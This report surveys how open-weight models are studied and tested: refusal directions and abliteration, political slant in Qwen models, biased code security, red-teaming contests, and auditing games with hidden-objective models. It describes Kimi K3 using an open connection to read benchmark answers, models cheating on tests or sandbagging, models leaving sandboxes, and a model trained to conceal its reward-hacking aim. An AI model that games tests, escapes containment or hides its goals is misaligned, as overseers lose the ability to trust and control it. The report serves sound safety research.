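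Suppose a model had only two activations, which average (1, 1) on casual letters and (4, 5) on formal ones. The formal average is 3 higher on the first activation and 4 higher on the second, so the two points are a distance of 5 apart. Dividing 3 and 4 by that distance gives (0.6, 0.8), the model's "formality direction". A new letter at (2, 3) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6 along this direction. The casual average scores 1.4 and the formal average 6.4, so the letter is slightly closer to casual.

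A researcher can also move the point while the model is writing. Moving it two units along the direction takes it to (3.2, 4.6) and raises the score to 5.6. If the model uses this pattern to choose its words, its text should become more formal. The move doesn't change anything the model represents at right angles to the direction. For example, the letter's score on (0.8, −0.6) is −0.2 both before and after.

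Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

### One direction in 13 chat models

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal largely depends on such a direction. Strengthening it made chat models refuse harmless requests, while suppressing it made them refuse far fewer harmful ones. Young (2026) notes in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that Arditi's team showed this across 13 models.

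A correlation would have been much weaker evidence. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in many ways, including their vocabulary, so a pattern could appear whenever someone mentions explosives and play no part in the decision to refuse. A classifier based on that pattern would still predict refusals well. In the intervention experiments, the request stayed the same and only the activations changed, so the change must have caused any difference in the replies. Strengthening the direction shows that it can produce a refusal, and suppressing it shows that the model's ordinary refusals depend on it.

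An intervention can still mislead if almost any disturbance would have had the same effect, so researchers also change random patterns for comparison. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that random internal features had much weaker and less consistent effects on refusal than the features they had linked to it.

The 2024 result led to abliteration, which alters a model's weights to make the suppression permanent. Many abliterated models are published, and some people misuse them, but they are also evidence about how refusal works and the behavior it hides.

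### Recognizing harm and declining to help

A model that declines to explain how to make a weapon may be both representing the request as harmful and starting a refusal. If one pattern did both, suppressing refusals would also stop the model from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

Several studies suggest that detecting harm and refusing are separate processes in a model. Joad and colleagues cite two of them. Zhang and Sun (2026) split refusal into one direction for detecting harm and another for carrying out the refusal, and Yeo and colleagues (2025) found separate sets of features for the two. An altered model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

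Young found a possible trace of this in 42 altered models. A search for typical refusal phrases counted 39.9% of their replies to harmful requests as refusals, while WildGuard, a language model that classifies replies, counted 31.5%. The counts differed mainly because warnings and disclaimers often came late in long answers that WildGuard classed as compliant. The warnings might show that the models still recognized the harm, or they might be stock phrases that the models attach to certain subjects.

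Some refusal may predate safety training. Joad and colleagues cite Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions, already refuse a substantial number of requests. Safety training may strengthen a tendency models picked up from ordinary text.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't harmful, sometimes because they lack a needed ability or the user left out essential information. Joad and colleagues tested whether all these refusals share one direction. They sorted prompts from four existing data sets into 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, incomplete questions, questions that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. They measured a direction for each category in three models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, each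 with 7 to 9 billion weights.

The directions were clearly different. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of about 53 to 66 degrees, and several pairs were close to right angles. Most were still related, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. Some of the similarity may be an artifact, because the researchers measured most of the directions against the same set of harmless prompts.

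Strengthening the directions had much more uniform effects. The researchers used 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unaltered model refused half of each group. Strengthening any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. Its accuracy at deciding what to refuse stayed near 50%, because it was now wrong about nearly all the harmless prompts.

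Once a model refuses everything, the directions can't differ in their effect, but Joad and colleagues report that the two refusal rates also rose together at lower strengths. The main exception was the direction for incomplete questions, which raised the rates only to 65% and 70% in Meta's Llama-3-8B and hardly changed them in Alibaba's Qwen-7B.

The directions did affect how the models refused. Strengthening the direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced replies emphasizing that the model isn't human. Strengthening the one for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, and strengthening the safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality.

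Suppressing the safety direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, but they still refused about 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unsupported and similar ones. The size of the drop for harmful requests is uncertain, because in another test in the same paper, on a mixed pool of refused prompts, the same suppression turned only 2% to 14% of refusals into answers. Suppressing a direction based on all 11 categories together reduced refusals much more broadly, which suggests that the categories share a component.

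The researchers looked for that component with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a small core of features that many kinds of refusal share, plus a longer list tied to particular styles or subjects, such as legal disclaimers. The labels for these features are rough. A language model helped to write them, and some features were labeled as being about harm in one data set and about missing abilities in another.

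This revises the 2024 account by showing that refusal has several parts, but one direction can still control how often a model refuses. The three models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and Joad and colleagues don't claim that the result holds for much larger ones.

### Are newer models harder to alter?

If refusal has several parts, developers might have trained newer models in ways that make refusal harder to remove. The developer of one removal method has said that older techniques increasingly fail on recent models. Young tested this claim on five pairs of older and newer releases from Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma, the Allen Institute's OLMo and Mistral's Small families. Young applied several removal methods to each model and measured how many of 972 harmful requests it still refused.

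Newer models did not consistently resist abliteration better than their predecessors. Across pairs and method types, the newer model kept between 26 percentage points less refusal and 37 points more. The largest increase, in the OLMo pair, was the only one that held up under both of Young's ways of allowing for chance differences between runs.

Some of the other differences depended on how Young measured them. The newer Mistral model refused 74% of the requests before alteration and the older one 56%, but afterward they refused about equally often. One type of method left more refusal in the newer Gemma model than in the older one, but only because of 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. On the public test sets, the newer Gemma kept less refusal than the older one.

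Repeating the process with a different random seed changed the refusal rate in the smallest pair by a median of 9.4 points, and by as much as 25. It also eliminated an apparent 14-point difference between the older and the newer model. Most of the study's results come from a single run per model and method, so they are good evidence against a uniform trend but weak evidence about any particular family.

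Young did not test why some models kept more of their refusals. One possible reason is self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for what researchers removed. Joad and colleagues cite a related finding that some refusal features stay inactive until someone suppresses earlier ones.

### What altered models can do

Abliteration would reveal little if it made the model's answers incoherent. Young gave the 42 altered models five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and programming. Their average scores ranged from 4.2 points below those of the original models to 0.9 points above, but one altered OLMo model lost 13 points on a programming test. Young treats differences of one or two points on a single test as noise.

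On 350 harmless prompts, the rate of mistaken refusals also fell significantly in 41 of the 42 altered models.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily make it more capable. Young cites a study in which removing them raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. Refusals may therefore hide how readily a model attempts a task without hiding much of its ability to complete it. An auditor who only counted answered requests would overstate how much capability the refusals had hidden.

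Abliteration can also change a model's behavior on tasks it wasn't refusing. Young cites one study in which altered models made more optimistic decisions on one such task. If a tester used an altered model to study how the original weighs risks, the alteration could account for the result.

### Slant without refusal

Removing refusals can only show what a model would have written instead. If the model answers with a patriotic statement, as DeepSeek-R1 usually did in the *R1dacted* study, it may not be refusing at all, so there may be nothing to remove.

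A study of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)*, describes deflection, propaganda and refusal as separate trained responses. Questions about Tiananmen get a deflection, a stock sentence about the assistant's main function. Other politically sensitive Chinese subjects get propaganda, harmful requests get a refusal much like those of Western models, and everything else gets a normal factual answer. The study found no stock deflection for Taiwan, so the model doesn't seem to pair every style with every subject. If the responses are this separate, suppressing refusals of harmful requests should leave the propaganda in place.

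Outsiders have also seen slanted answers without refusals in other generations of Qwen. *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* reported in 2024 that some of the model's answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's position. In China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026), a Qwen3 model repeatedly produced the same list of instructions for answering a question about China, including one to be positive. The model then described the country's achievements on climate change and the benefits of its Belt and Road infrastructure program, and mentioned no negatives. When the testers substituted the United States, Kenya or Belgium, the instructions were to use neutral and objective language. The model may have made up the instructions, but its one-sided answer about China is evidence of slant either way.

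Hirundo, which sells modified versions of Qwen, has published the largest before-and-after differences. Luria reports that 89.8% of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's answers to Hirundo's own set of politically sensitive questions were censored or aligned with the Party. After Hirundo edited the weights, the figure fell to 2.8%. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), the anoni.net community's account in Chinese, reports that the figure for the programming model Qwen3-Coder fell from 46.6% to 4.0% on the same test.

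These figures don't show whether slant survives the removal of refusals. The 89.8% score is for the model as Alibaba released it, and Hirundo's edit targeted political alignment, not refusals in general. The score also combines censored answers with slanted ones, so the drop could have come mostly from fewer censored answers or mostly from fewer slanted ones. Interpretic AI's edited Qwen doesn't settle the question either, because its published score counts only answers judged to be censored.

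Other work suggests that developers' political restrictions and their safety training can change separately. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes removing a model's refusals on politically sensitive subjects while keeping its refusals of harmful requests. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports a similar separation in 17 decision models, all built on Qwen. Decision models are small models that decide what a larger AI system may answer or do.

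Hirundo gave these models 496 pairs of requests, each with one request about China and a comparable one about somewhere else. On a 100-point scale, Perplexity's model rated the requests about China an average of 16 points more deserving of restriction than their counterparts. After Hirundo's edit, the gap was 4.8 points. The gap shrank by 46% to 82% in 16 of the models, and the other had almost no gap to begin with. No model lost more than a point of accuracy on a public benchmark, and the edited models still blocked harmful requests. However, the test measured only how readily a model restricts a subject, not the slant of what it writes. Hirundo also has an interest in showing that its edit works.

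A direct test would suppress only the refusals and have the same graders score the answers for slant before and after the change. It would also have to cover more than one developer, because some Chinese models readily criticize the government, as Ozerov (2026) found in *How pro-China are Chinese models?* When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations and others.

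### Is an altered model still evidence about the original?

An altered model is a different model, which is a reason to doubt that its answers reveal anything about the original. Young measured how different the altered models were by taking each original model's answers to 350 harmless prompts and calculating how much less likely the altered version was to write them.

The loss ranged from 0.004 to 0.279 nats per token (a nat is a unit based on the natural logarithm). A typical 50-token answer is therefore about 18% less likely than before at the low end (e^(−0.004 × 50) ≈ 0.82) and about a million times less likely at the high end. The altered model may still express the same facts in other words, but "the same model without the refusals" describes some altered models much better than others. Models that changed more by this measure also tended to lose more capability.

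The objection's importance depends on what the tester wants to learn. If an altered model gives a detailed and correct account of a banned event, the information was almost certainly in the original weights, because suppressing a pattern doesn't add names and dates to a model. This argument fails if the alteration included further training on the subject.

Wrong answers are harder to interpret. Young cites an experiment in which researchers trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects, then used jailbreaks to get around the refusals. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%, though the models could answer the questions before that training. Jailbreaks aren't the same as abliteration, but the result shows that a model can be able to answer a question correctly and still get it wrong after someone bypasses its refusal.

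The objection is strongest for opinions and preferences. If an altered model praises or condemns a government, there is no outside fact to check the answer against, and the original model may have no settled view behind its refusal. The original tends to produce certain text under certain conditions, and the alteration changed those conditions.

Testers can reduce this uncertainty by trying to get the same answer from the original model, either by prefilling, which Rager and Bau used on DeepSeek-R1, or by asking the question many times. Neither method changes the weights, so if the original and altered models give the same account, the alteration probably didn't create it. Testers can also alter random patterns by a similar amount for comparison. In the code-security study by Li and colleagues, random changes alone reversed several verdicts, so a few changed answers are weak evidence that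 a targeted alteration had a specific effect.

### Comparing two models from the inside

Researchers can avoid the problem by leaving both models unaltered and comparing their activations, which is called model diffing. One common tool, the crosscoder, learns a single set of features from two models and shows which features they share and which are found mostly in one. Joad and colleagues cite Boughorbel and colleagues (2025), who used it to find how training had changed features related to safety and instruction following.

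Unlike abliteration, this method doesn't require the researcher to choose a behavior in advance, so it can find differences that nobody thought to test for. But it needs the activations of both models, which in practice means having both sets of weights.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended the method to models with different designs, whose activations don't correspond one to one. They reported a feature related to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and one related to American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A search for refusals alone would probably have missed the Llama feature, because a model can favor the United States without declining any questions.

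A feature's label is an interpretation of the texts that activate it. A feature that responds to Party slogans could help the model recognize propaganda or write it, so researchers have to strengthen or suppress the feature and see whether the answers change. The choice of models also limits what a comparison can explain. If researchers compare a model before and after one stage of training, any differences must come from that stage. Qwen and Llama differ in their data, design and training, so a feature found in only one could come from any of these.

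## What outside testers have found in downloaded models

Most outsiders who test downloaded models use red-teaming, which means sending prompts and checking the replies for harmful or unintended behavior. They don't edit weights or compare activations. Customers of a hosted service can red-team too, but a downloaded model stays the same while people test it.

An outsider who doubts a result from a downloaded model can check it by downloading the same file and sending the same prompts, even years later. On a hosted service, the provider may have changed the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2 Instant. The developer of a downloaded model also can't close a tester's account for sending suspicious prompts, and no filter removes replies unless the tester installs one. Hosted filters can obstruct defenders as well as attackers. After an AI model under test broke into Hugging Face's systems in the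 summer of 2026, the company tried to analyze the attack with leading American models but ran into their safeguards. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

Repeating a test fairly still requires the same quantization, chat template and sampling settings. The drawback of permanence is that a developer can't repair a flaw in copies people have already downloaded.

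### Who does the testing

Contests attract the most people. At the DEF CON security conference, competitors tried to break a version of the Allen Institute's OLMo that used WildGuard as its safety filter, and a panel of judges evaluated each flaw they reported. Competitors could submit flaws through a website or through Inspect, free testing software from the UK's AISI. In an account published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, one of the winners described Inspect's automated testing as a large advantage.

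ROOST, an organization that develops open safety tools, held a smaller, more collaborative event with OpenAI and Hugging Face, a hackathon where some of the 75 participants tested how well open-weight safety models withstood jailbreaks. Volunteers run ongoing projects such as SpeechMap, and developers examine their competitors' models, as Cohere did with Qwen3.8. Security companies have published several studies of the code that Chinese models write, while government institutes in the United States and Britain mostly measure what the models can do.

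The organizer's purpose influences what testers find and publish. Contest organizers reward surprising flaws, and security companies benefit from flaws that worry their customers. Neither has much reason to publish a long list of tests that the model passed.

### OpenAI's contest for gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI opened the best-known contest on August 5, 2025, the day it released the gpt-oss models. It offered $500,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, for previously unknown flaws in gpt-oss-20b. Infosecurity Magazine reported that this smaller model could run on most desktops and laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory, so competitors didn't need a data center. According to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), from MCML, a machine learning institute in Munich, the contest drew more than 5,900 participants and over 600 teams.

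Each team could submit up to five distinct issues. *Red-Teaming Challenge*, a summary of the rules, says each issue needed a reproducible report, with the data in separate files. Teams also had to describe their strategy, their tools and how they found the flaws. The judges, who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, could therefore check an entry against the same weights. Ten winners received $50,000 each.

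Several of the recognized entries concerned the model's reasoning. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, a competitor's account in ndurner, describes a project by Charles Ye and Jasmine C. on the instruction hierarchy, the rule that some instructions take priority over others. Ye and Jasmine C. showed that gpt-oss-20b could give invented reasoning about a nonexistent policy more weight than its real instructions. The model receives instructions and reasoning as a single sequence of tokens, so it has to learn which parts to trust.

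Shuo Chen's team, which finished in the top 20, also found weaknesses in safeguards that rely on reasoning. It recommended safety training that doesn't depend on a particular chat template. This is especially important for open-weight models because local users can change the template.

ndurner, who wrote the symposium account, received an honorable mention for a different problem. In *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, ndurner reports that the model behaved inconsistently when it appeared to suspect an evaluation, and that the judges praised the entry as work on sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. Outsiders can repeat this work, but not AISI's count of how often Claude Mythos 5.2 remarked on being tested.

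Holistic AI, one of the ten winners, studied the model's use as an agent and concluded that companies need to govern the whole system around a model. The conclusion is reasonable, since an agent's tools determine how much damage a bad reply can do, but it also benefits Holistic AI, which sells software for that purpose.

The contest's design limits what anyone can infer from the winning entries. OpenAI asked for "novel" vulnerabilities, as Weedon (2025) noted in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* two days after the launch, so a common and serious flaw that people already knew about would have earned nothing. A successful entry proves that a flaw exists, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter it. The contest also can't show whether gpt-oss-20b is less safe than other models, because nobody ran a comparable $500,000 contest for them.

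### Does the code get worse for some customers?

Three security companies have investigated whether Chinese models write less secure code for customers the Chinese government dislikes. If they do, many businesses would be affected, since Chinese models accounted for 41% of all Hugging Face downloads over the past year, according to Luria's report for Hirundo. Running a model locally keeps a company's data on its own machines, but it wouldn't protect against this problem because the weakness would be in the code the model writes.

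CrowdStrike, an American security company, published the first of the three studies, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, in November 2025. Its researchers tested the full weights of DeepSeek-R1 so that filters in DeepSeek's app or API couldn't affect the results. They gave the model 50 programming tasks and changed only the system prompt, which described the customer. A prompt might ask for code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They tried 121 descriptions and ran each task five times with each one, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

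When the prompt described no customer, 19% of R1's code was vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%. The relative increase is 43%, or about 8 more vulnerable programs in every 100.

Each description was tested with 250 prompts (50 tasks, five times each). If both percentages come from groups of that size, a rough calculation puts the gap at about 2.2 standard errors (p ≈ 0.03). With 120 descriptions compared against the baseline, chance alone would produce three or four gaps this large. But CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong. Together, these results are stronger evidence than the Tibet result alone, because the three subjects have nothing in common that should affect programming.

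The grading adds some uncertainty because a language model scored the code and a person checked only 85 of its scores. The grading model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy in that sample, but 85 checks spread over 121 descriptions are too few to show whether it was equally accurate for all of them. Politically sensitive names in the code might also have affected its scores.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always agreed. When it refused, its reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the program, but its final reply was a single line. CrowdStrike could read the plan because it was running the weights. These refusals complicate the comparison of code quality, because a model can only write vulnerable code for the requests it accepts.

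The study's most striking example was a web app for a Uyghur community organization. R1 wrote a working site but left out the login check, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Every repeat attempt had severe flaws, while versions for a football fan club had milder ones. The researchers had designed this prompt to include many of the triggers they had already identified, so it shows the problem at its worst.

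### Two follow-ups on Qwen3-Coder

Booz Allen, a large American government contractor, extended the question to five models in *What's in America's Code?* (May 2026). The researchers used eight programming tasks and 27 descriptions of the customer, including harmless ones such as a local restaurant. When the customer was a US federal agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%. Scores also rose for two other Chinese models, from DeepSeek and MiniMax, one by 5% and the other by 20%. The score for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did not change, and the score for Claude Opus 4.6, the only American model, fell by 18%.

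This partly supports CrowdStrike's finding, with a different company, different models and a different customer. It gives less support to a general claim about Chinese models, because one of the four showed no effect and another had an increase of only 5%. A single American model is also a small comparison group. Booz Allen's technical appendix reports that refusals left only 1,016 of 3,389 runs with code to score. If a model refuses hard tasks more often for one customer than another, the remaining programs are not comparable.

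The appendix is less reliable on refusals. It states that every Chinese model refused the China version of each request and accepted a matching version about Russia "in all cases". But its chart of refusal rates for China-related tasks shows none above 80%.

Hirundo's October 2026 study used the simplest design. The researchers ran Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct themselves and had it repeatedly build the same web service, where users could create accounts and save private text. They changed only the phrase that named the client. They then attacked each finished app with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark, and counted the app as exploitable if at least one attack worked. This is a better measure than a language model's rating of the code, because each attack either succeeds or fails.

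Hirundo had the model build 190 apps for each named client and 380 for neutral clients. Of the apps for a US defense contractor, 70% were exploitable, compared with 59% for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any user read everyone else's private text, compared with about a third of the neutral apps. Adding security instructions to the prompt didn't help, as 74% of the US contractor's apps and 59% of the neutral ones were exploitable.

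| Study | Models | Programming tasks | How it judged the code | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | DeepSeek-R1, with others for comparison | 50 | A language model, with 85 scores checked by a person | 19% vulnerable with no customer named, 27.2% for a control system in Tibet |
| Booz Allen | Four Chinese, one American | 8 | Several scoring methods | Vulnerability score up 130% in Qwen3-Coder for a US agency |
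| Luria | Qwen3-Coder, original and edited | 1 in the main test | Working attacks | 59% exploitable for a Chinese contractor, 70% for an American one |

Hirundo's 70% and 59% figures describe one task, so the result is narrower than its headline suggests and can't serve as an average for Qwen3-Coder's work. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that the researchers chose this task because it had the clearest gap in a small sample of 11. They also picked the American and Hong Kong clients as deliberate edge cases.

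The three headline gaps don't all use the same comparison. Luria compares the American contractor with the Chinese one, but the Hong Kong group with the neutral clients. Four kinds of client and two kinds of flaw allow 12 pairwise comparisons, not counting the tests with security instructions. The anoni.net community reports that all three gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, according to Hirundo's statistical tests. But those tests overstate the evidence unless Hirundo chose the three comparisons in advance.

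Hirundo then edited the weights to remove the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and repeated the test. None of the three gaps was still statistically significant, but smaller gaps may have remained, because a gap between two groups of 190 apps has to be about 10 percentage points to be significant at the usual level. In another comparison, the edited model still wrote significantly different code for the American contractor and the neutral clients. Hirundo interprets this to mean that the effect had moved from the client's country to the type of organization.

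All three companies have something to gain from alarming results. CrowdStrike sells security products. Booz Allen calls for a ban on Chinese models in American government and critical infrastructure, and promotes its own ability to test them. Hirundo sells the remedy, and Leybovich describes how in November it released patches for 17 more models along with measurements of their bias. These interests are a good reason to want independent testers to repeat the work.

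Hirundo's study is the easiest to repeat, because the original model, the edited model and the attacks are all public. By November 1, eleven days after publication, the anoni.net community had found no one who had repeated it. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen list their descriptions of customers but replace some company names with placeholders, so outsiders can repeat most, but not all, of those conditions.

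### Why these studies can't establish intent

Luria describes the two earlier studies, by Booz Allen and CrowdStrike, as early evidence of backdoors, hidden weaknesses that someone has planted, but neither company drew that conclusion. Booz Allen reports that the models did not insert backdoors and that it has no proof of intentional flaws. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code.

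CrowdStrike suggests emergent misalignment instead, in which training for one purpose has unwanted effects elsewhere. If DeepSeek trained R1 to respond negatively to Falun Gong as a political subject, the model might also have learned, without anyone planning it, to do worse work on programming tasks that mention the name.

The gap could also have a cause unrelated to politics. A model might write a longer, more elaborate program for a defense contractor than for a football club, which leaves more places for mistakes. The gap that remained in Hirundo's edited model fits this explanation. The difference between American and Chinese contractors is harder to explain this way, although a model might have learned from its training text to associate different kinds of software with each.

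CrowdStrike also tested a distilled version of R1 built on Llama and found that its code was often even more biased than R1's. This is surprising if R1's political training caused the weaker code, as CrowdStrike suggests, because Naseh and colleagues had found that distilled versions censored almost none of the political questions that R1 censored. The code bias may have passed to the distilled model in some other way, or it may have a separate cause.

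Hirundo's edit shows that changing the weights can shrink the gap, which is evidence about where the behavior is but not about who put it there. Hirundo acknowledges that it can't tell whether anyone created the gap on purpose. Further training can also change behavior unrelated to the subject of the training. A useful control would be a copy of the model given a similar amount of training on an unrelated subject. If its gaps also shrank, the removal of political alignment would not be the explanation.

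As with Qwen3.8's upload attempt, more tests of the finished model wouldn't settle the question. The developer's training data, its instructions to staff, and copies of the model from before and after political training would be much more informative. Intent may matter to a government deciding on a ban, but a company that uses the code faces the same average risk either way.

### What government institutes measured

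Government evaluators have less of a commercial stake in the results, and they usually test more models on more tasks. In 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with leading American ones on 19 benchmarks and found that DeepSeek's performed significantly worse, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

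CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November, soon after its release. It was the most capable Chinese model at the time but behind the leading American models overall. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, it scored 40.0, the same as DeepSeek V3.1, while GPT-5 scored 73.5. On one mathematics test it scored 93.1, and GPT-5 scored 91.8.

CAISI also measured political bias by calculating what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points a model's answers agreed with. Unlike a count of refusals, this score would rise if a model gave a long patriotic reply. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. The Chinese figure was similar to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

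CAISI's page on Kimi K2 Thinking doesn't state whether the evaluators ran downloaded weights or used a hosted service. The choice probably makes little difference to the mathematics scores, but it could greatly affect the political ones.

UK AISI and CAISI almost certainly tested a hosted version of Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, a week after Moonshot released the model and before it planned to publish the weights. The institutes note that the hosting arrangement limited them to a selection of tests.

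K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had scored 24%. But K3 did not achieve the most serious result, full control over what the target program executes, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest American models achieved it in 20 on average. K3 also completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

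The institutes tested the American models with their providers' safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers can't arrange that, so outsiders couldn't have reproduced that half of the comparison. Outsiders with enough hardware can check the K3 half now that Moonshot has released the model's weights.

Tests of an open-weight model's safeguards should be interpreted differently from tests of its abilities. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who host such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards however well they resist jailbreaks. The resistance still helps protect a business that runs the model as published and worries about hostile users, though it does little against someone who downloads the weights to misuse them. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI similarly warns that defenders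 against cyberattacks have a "short window" before today's leading capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

### Kimi K3 and the open connection

Two weeks after the joint assessment, K3 was in the news for leaving a test environment. Frontier Security, an American startup, had been testing how well the model could do defensive security work in a sandbox that should have had no internet access. K3 found that it could reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes how the model downloaded the benchmark's public files and searched them for the answers.

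Frontier ran the test independently with Inspect, free software from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that competitors had also used at DEF CON (Insurance Journal, 2026). Early reports made it sound as if K3 had escaped from a government facility. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) said the model had found its way out of a sandbox from the institute. Frontier described the open connection as a leak in the sandbox. AISI called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said users are responsible for configuring Inspect.

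K3 used a connection that was already open, so it didn't break through anything. But it ignored the purpose of the test, and Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, took this as a sign that K3 lacks guardrails found in other models. One incident can't support that comparison. AISI had reported in July that every model it tested on security tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time, and Axios gives a rate of 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also left test environments that summer and broken into outside systems, which K3 did not do. This doesn't prove that K3 is safer. *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (Chivers, 2026) points out that the answers were freely available, so K3 had no need to hack anything.

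Singer also said that the lack of guardrails makes K3 "a very good hacking model". But in the government assessment, K3 would attempt attacks but was much less successful at them than the leading American models.

Frontier's broader warning has better support. According to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), any capable model that can run commands might find a similar opening, so a high score may reflect a flaw in the test environment. Frontier recommends that testers block network access by default and check what the model did as well as its final answer. Because K3's weights are public, other testers can also deliberately leave the same connection open and count how often K3 uses it compared with other models.

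## Do auditors with deeper access find more?

Outside testers of a downloaded model can't know which flaws they missed, so it is hard to judge whether reading the model's activations or training it further would have revealed more than prompting did. Researchers have tried to settle the question with auditing games, in which a red team trains a model to have a hidden behavior and a blue team tries to find it without being told what it is. The red team knows the correct answer, so it can grade the blue team's report, which lets researchers compare auditors with different kinds of access.

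### Four teams and one hidden objective

Anthropic ran the best-known early auditing game in March 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The red team built its model around flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. It invented 52 flaws, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. It trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing all 52, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, so it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. The red team then trained it not to admit this aim.

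Each of the four blue teams had to explain one of the model's odd habits and list others with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the training data, failed.

The winning teams had deeper access to the model, but that may not be why they won. Their breakthrough was finding the small part of the training data that described the 52 flaws, after which they could read the list or ask the model for it. Only one team worked without the data, so the game can't separate the value of the data from the value of the weights. Like that team, someone who downloads an open-weight model usually has no training data. Anthropic itself advises against drawing strong conclusions from how four teams performed.

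The fastest win took one researcher 90 minutes and did involve the model's activations. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors and looked at which features a sparse autoencoder found in its activations. One feature led to the documents about reward models, but Anthropic later found them just as well by typing the same sentence into an ordinary search of the training data.

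The features were more useful for explaining a particular habit, such as adding chocolate to recipes. When Anthropic searched the data with one of the model's chocolate omelette recipes, it found only other recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward model flaws, and switching them on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

Anthropic's model was also unusually likely to reveal its flaws. Given an empty prompt, it revealed information about them in 2.4% of its texts, which one of the researchers called an artifact of how they had trained it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model, built from Llama 3.3 70B and published with its training data. Asking for a continuation of a text about an assistant with strange habits had exposed the secret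 in 11.4% of samples from Anthropic's model, but the rate was close to zero on the open copy.

The researchers did find a feature that was active where the copy exploited a flaw. The same feature also responds to chemistry and other technical writing, so an auditor who didn't know the answer might have ignored it. They didn't run a game with the copy, so we don't know whether the feature would have helped anyone win.

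### AuditBench: 56 models and an automated auditor

A game with human teams is hard to repeat because the players learn the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors instilled by one of four methods. Some versions flattered every user, while others subtly favored Russia's interests or gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

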